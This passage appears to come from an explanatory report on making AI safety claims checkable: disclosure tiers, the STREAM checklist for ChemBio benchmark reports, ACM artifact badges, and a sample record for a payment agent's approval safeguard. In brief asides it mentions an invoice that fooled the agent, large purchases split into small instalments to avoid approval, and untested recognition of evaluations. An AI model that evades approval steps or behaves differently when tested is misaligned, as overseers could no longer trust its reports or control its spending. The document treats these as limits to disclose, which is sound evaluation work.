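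A reader can't answer the second question, however, if the company doesn't disclose what it tested.

### Are the most important claims the hardest to check?

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that in most of machine learning, researchers disclose more when more depends on a claim, but that the reverse is often true in AI safety. They call this an "evidential inversion". Researchers who report a result on a standard image-recognition test usually share the code, the model and the test images so that others can rerun it. But a claim that a leading model gives no dangerous help with weapons may be published with only a prose summary, even though a government might rely on it.

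The pattern is plausible, and the transparency index found a similar lack of disclosure for safeguard tests, but there is little evidence for a general rule. Vishwarupe and colleagues rate five broad types of claim by their own judgement, using earlier transparency studies, and don't count how many individual claims others could reproduce. Subject matter may also explain much of the pattern, since tests about weapons are both unusually important and unusually risky to publish.

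Their remedy is for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to require a claim inventory with any paper that makes such claims. The authors of a paper would list each safety claim, the materials needed to check it and the remaining uncertainty. They would also say which version they tested, in what environment, and which parts of the system were active. Each claim would then go into one of three disclosure tiers:

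| Tier | When it applies | Who can examine the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication wouldn't materially increase the risk of harm | Anyone | An ordinary scientific conclusion |
| Controlled | Publication would be risky, but confidential review is possible | A confidential panel or approved auditors | A strong conclusion with stated qualifications |
| Restricted | Even confidential review isn't feasible | Nobody outside | Background information, but not a decision to release a model |

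Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the controlled tier with an invented paper. Its authors claim that a model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 secret prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The panel accepts the claim within its stated scope but publishes three caveats. The AI judge's verdicts differed from those of most human reviewers on about 8% of a sample, and nobody had tested the model as an agent with tools or checked whether it recognised the test. A reader would learn a good deal about the evidence without seeing the prompts.

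### Evidence that is too dangerous to publish

One objection is that some evidence should stay secret. A detailed set of questions and answers about making a biological weapon could help someone make one. On a smaller scale, if the payment company published the exact invoice wording that once fooled its agent, fraudsters could try it on customers who hadn't updated.

Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that evidence kept from the public can still be shown to some people. Medical ethics boards already review confidential patient data, and security teams examine software flaws before anyone announces them. The payment company could give the invoice wording to its laboratory and publish only the number of failures.

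This answers most of the objection, but confidential reviewers, like other outside assessors, could leak secrets or have ties to AI companies. The proposal therefore bars anyone from reviewing work by people they have recently collaborated with. The panel would also start too small to check every system card. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that each paper would take 40 to 60 hours of panel time, and they would start with at most five papers per conference cycle.

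Claims in the restricted tier are harder to treat fairly. A developer might have excellent evidence that it can't share with anyone, so its claim would carry little weight despite being true. That is reasonable, because outsiders can't tell whether secret evidence is excellent or poor. However, the rule might encourage developers to replace a realistic but sensitive test with a milder one that reviewers are allowed to see. Reviewers would then need to ask what the milder test leaves out.

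The proposal's biggest limitation is that companies publish many important safety claims in their own reports and never submit them to a conference. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect companies to want the prestige of peer review. Some will, but a company with weak evidence could publish the claim on its own website instead.

### The STREAM checklist

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed 28 criteria for AI companies' own reports on benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies and elsewhere. The criteria cover why a test is relevant to a threat, how its makers built and graded it, what the testers did to get the model's best performance, the results, a comparison such as human experts' scores, and the conclusions the developer drew. If some details are too sensitive to publish, an independent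 body can see them and confirm in the report that it has done so.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria in its summary, 16 were at least partly satisfied by at least one report. No report satisfied the other seven, which included giving an example question and stating what evidence would disprove the developer's conclusion. All three authors had helped write STREAM, but they asked the companies to comment before finalising the scores. The companies had published their reports before STREAM existed, so the results don't show that any of them ignored it.

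In the o3 report, OpenAI reported the same score, 59%, for o3 and the older model o1 on a virology test in which the model had to choose one correct answer. The test's makers later ran a harder version, in which the model had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, but a reader who didn't know how much the format mattered could have concluded that o3 was no more capable than o1.

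The Gemini report had another gap, as it compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the rest. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had answered a harder version of one test, but it makes the scores much easier to interpret.

STREAM rates how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is. If the payment company tried one invoice 3,000 times and described this in full, its report could score well on a similar checklist, but a reader would at least be able to see that the test used only one invoice.

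### Badges for research materials

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, puts badges on research papers to show what other people have checked. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020) sets out three kinds of badge, which a paper can carry in any combination. "Artifacts" are materials such as software, data and test scripts. The validation badge comes in two forms, so the table has four rows:

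| Badge | What it means | How the payment company's test could earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | The authors have put relevant materials in a public archive | The company archives its test scripts, which nobody else has to run |
| Artifacts Evaluated | Reviewers have found the materials documented, complete and usable | Reviewers run the scripts, perhaps in confidence |
| Results Reproduced | Another team has obtained the main results with the authors' materials | A laboratory reruns the company's scripts and gets the same result |
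| Results Replicated | Another team has obtained the main results with its own materials | A laboratory writes its own attempts and gets the same result |

Readers could easily mistake the "Available" badge for a sign of approval, but authors can earn it by archiving only the data behind their charts. A promise to make materials available later does not qualify under the conference checklist in sysartifacts' *Badges*.

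The meaning of a badge can also depend on its date. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that ACM swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" to match usage in other sciences. A "Results Replicated" badge from 2019 therefore means what "Results Reproduced" means today. ACM now puts a version number on each badge. Anyone who publishes maturity levels would also be wise to link to the definitions of those levels.

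### A completed record for the payment safeguard

The payment company could publish the following record with its claim. Its format is only a suggestion, like the four levels themselves.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In 500 attempts, an outside laboratory got no single payment above $100 past the approval step. |
| Version | 2.3, with the approval step switched on and the threshold set at $100 |
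| Level | Externally validated |
| Evidence | The laboratory's April report and test log. The company's own 2,000 attempts in March, also without a failure, are supporting evidence at the tested-locally level. |
| Tester | An independent laboratory, which designed the attempts and controlled its report. The company paid its fee. |
| Setting | A test copy of the payment system, using dollar invoices that the laboratory wrote |
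| Limits | The test didn't cover purchases split into payments of $100 or less. Nobody has compared the test invoices with customers' real ones. The result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.6%, or more if the attempts were similar to each other. |
| Expiry | 31 October, or earlier if the company changes the version, the model or the settings |

The claim includes the words "single payment" and the number of attempts because the experiment by Yavchitz and colleagues suggests that readers may not adjust for limits listed separately. The level applies only to that claim. If the company also wants to say that managers read the requests they approve, it needs a separate record, which would probably start at the defined level.

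The expiry date is a judgement. Six months after the test might be too late if suppliers often change their payment methods, and the company could set an earlier date without repeating the test.

Many customers won't read eight rows. In the interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of AI labels, some people worried that technical measurements would overwhelm or bore ordinary users. The sales page could link to the record and use a shorter version: "In April, an outside laboratory tried 500 times to get a payment above $100 past version 2.3 without approval, and failed every time. The agent can still make large purchases without approval if it pays in small instalments."

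The company could test the new wording by showing it to half of a group of buyers and showing the other half "Our agent cannot spend money without approval". It could then ask everyone whether the agent would request approval before buying $1,200 of office chairs in twelve instalments. If both groups mostly said yes, the company would need to rewrite the sentence again.
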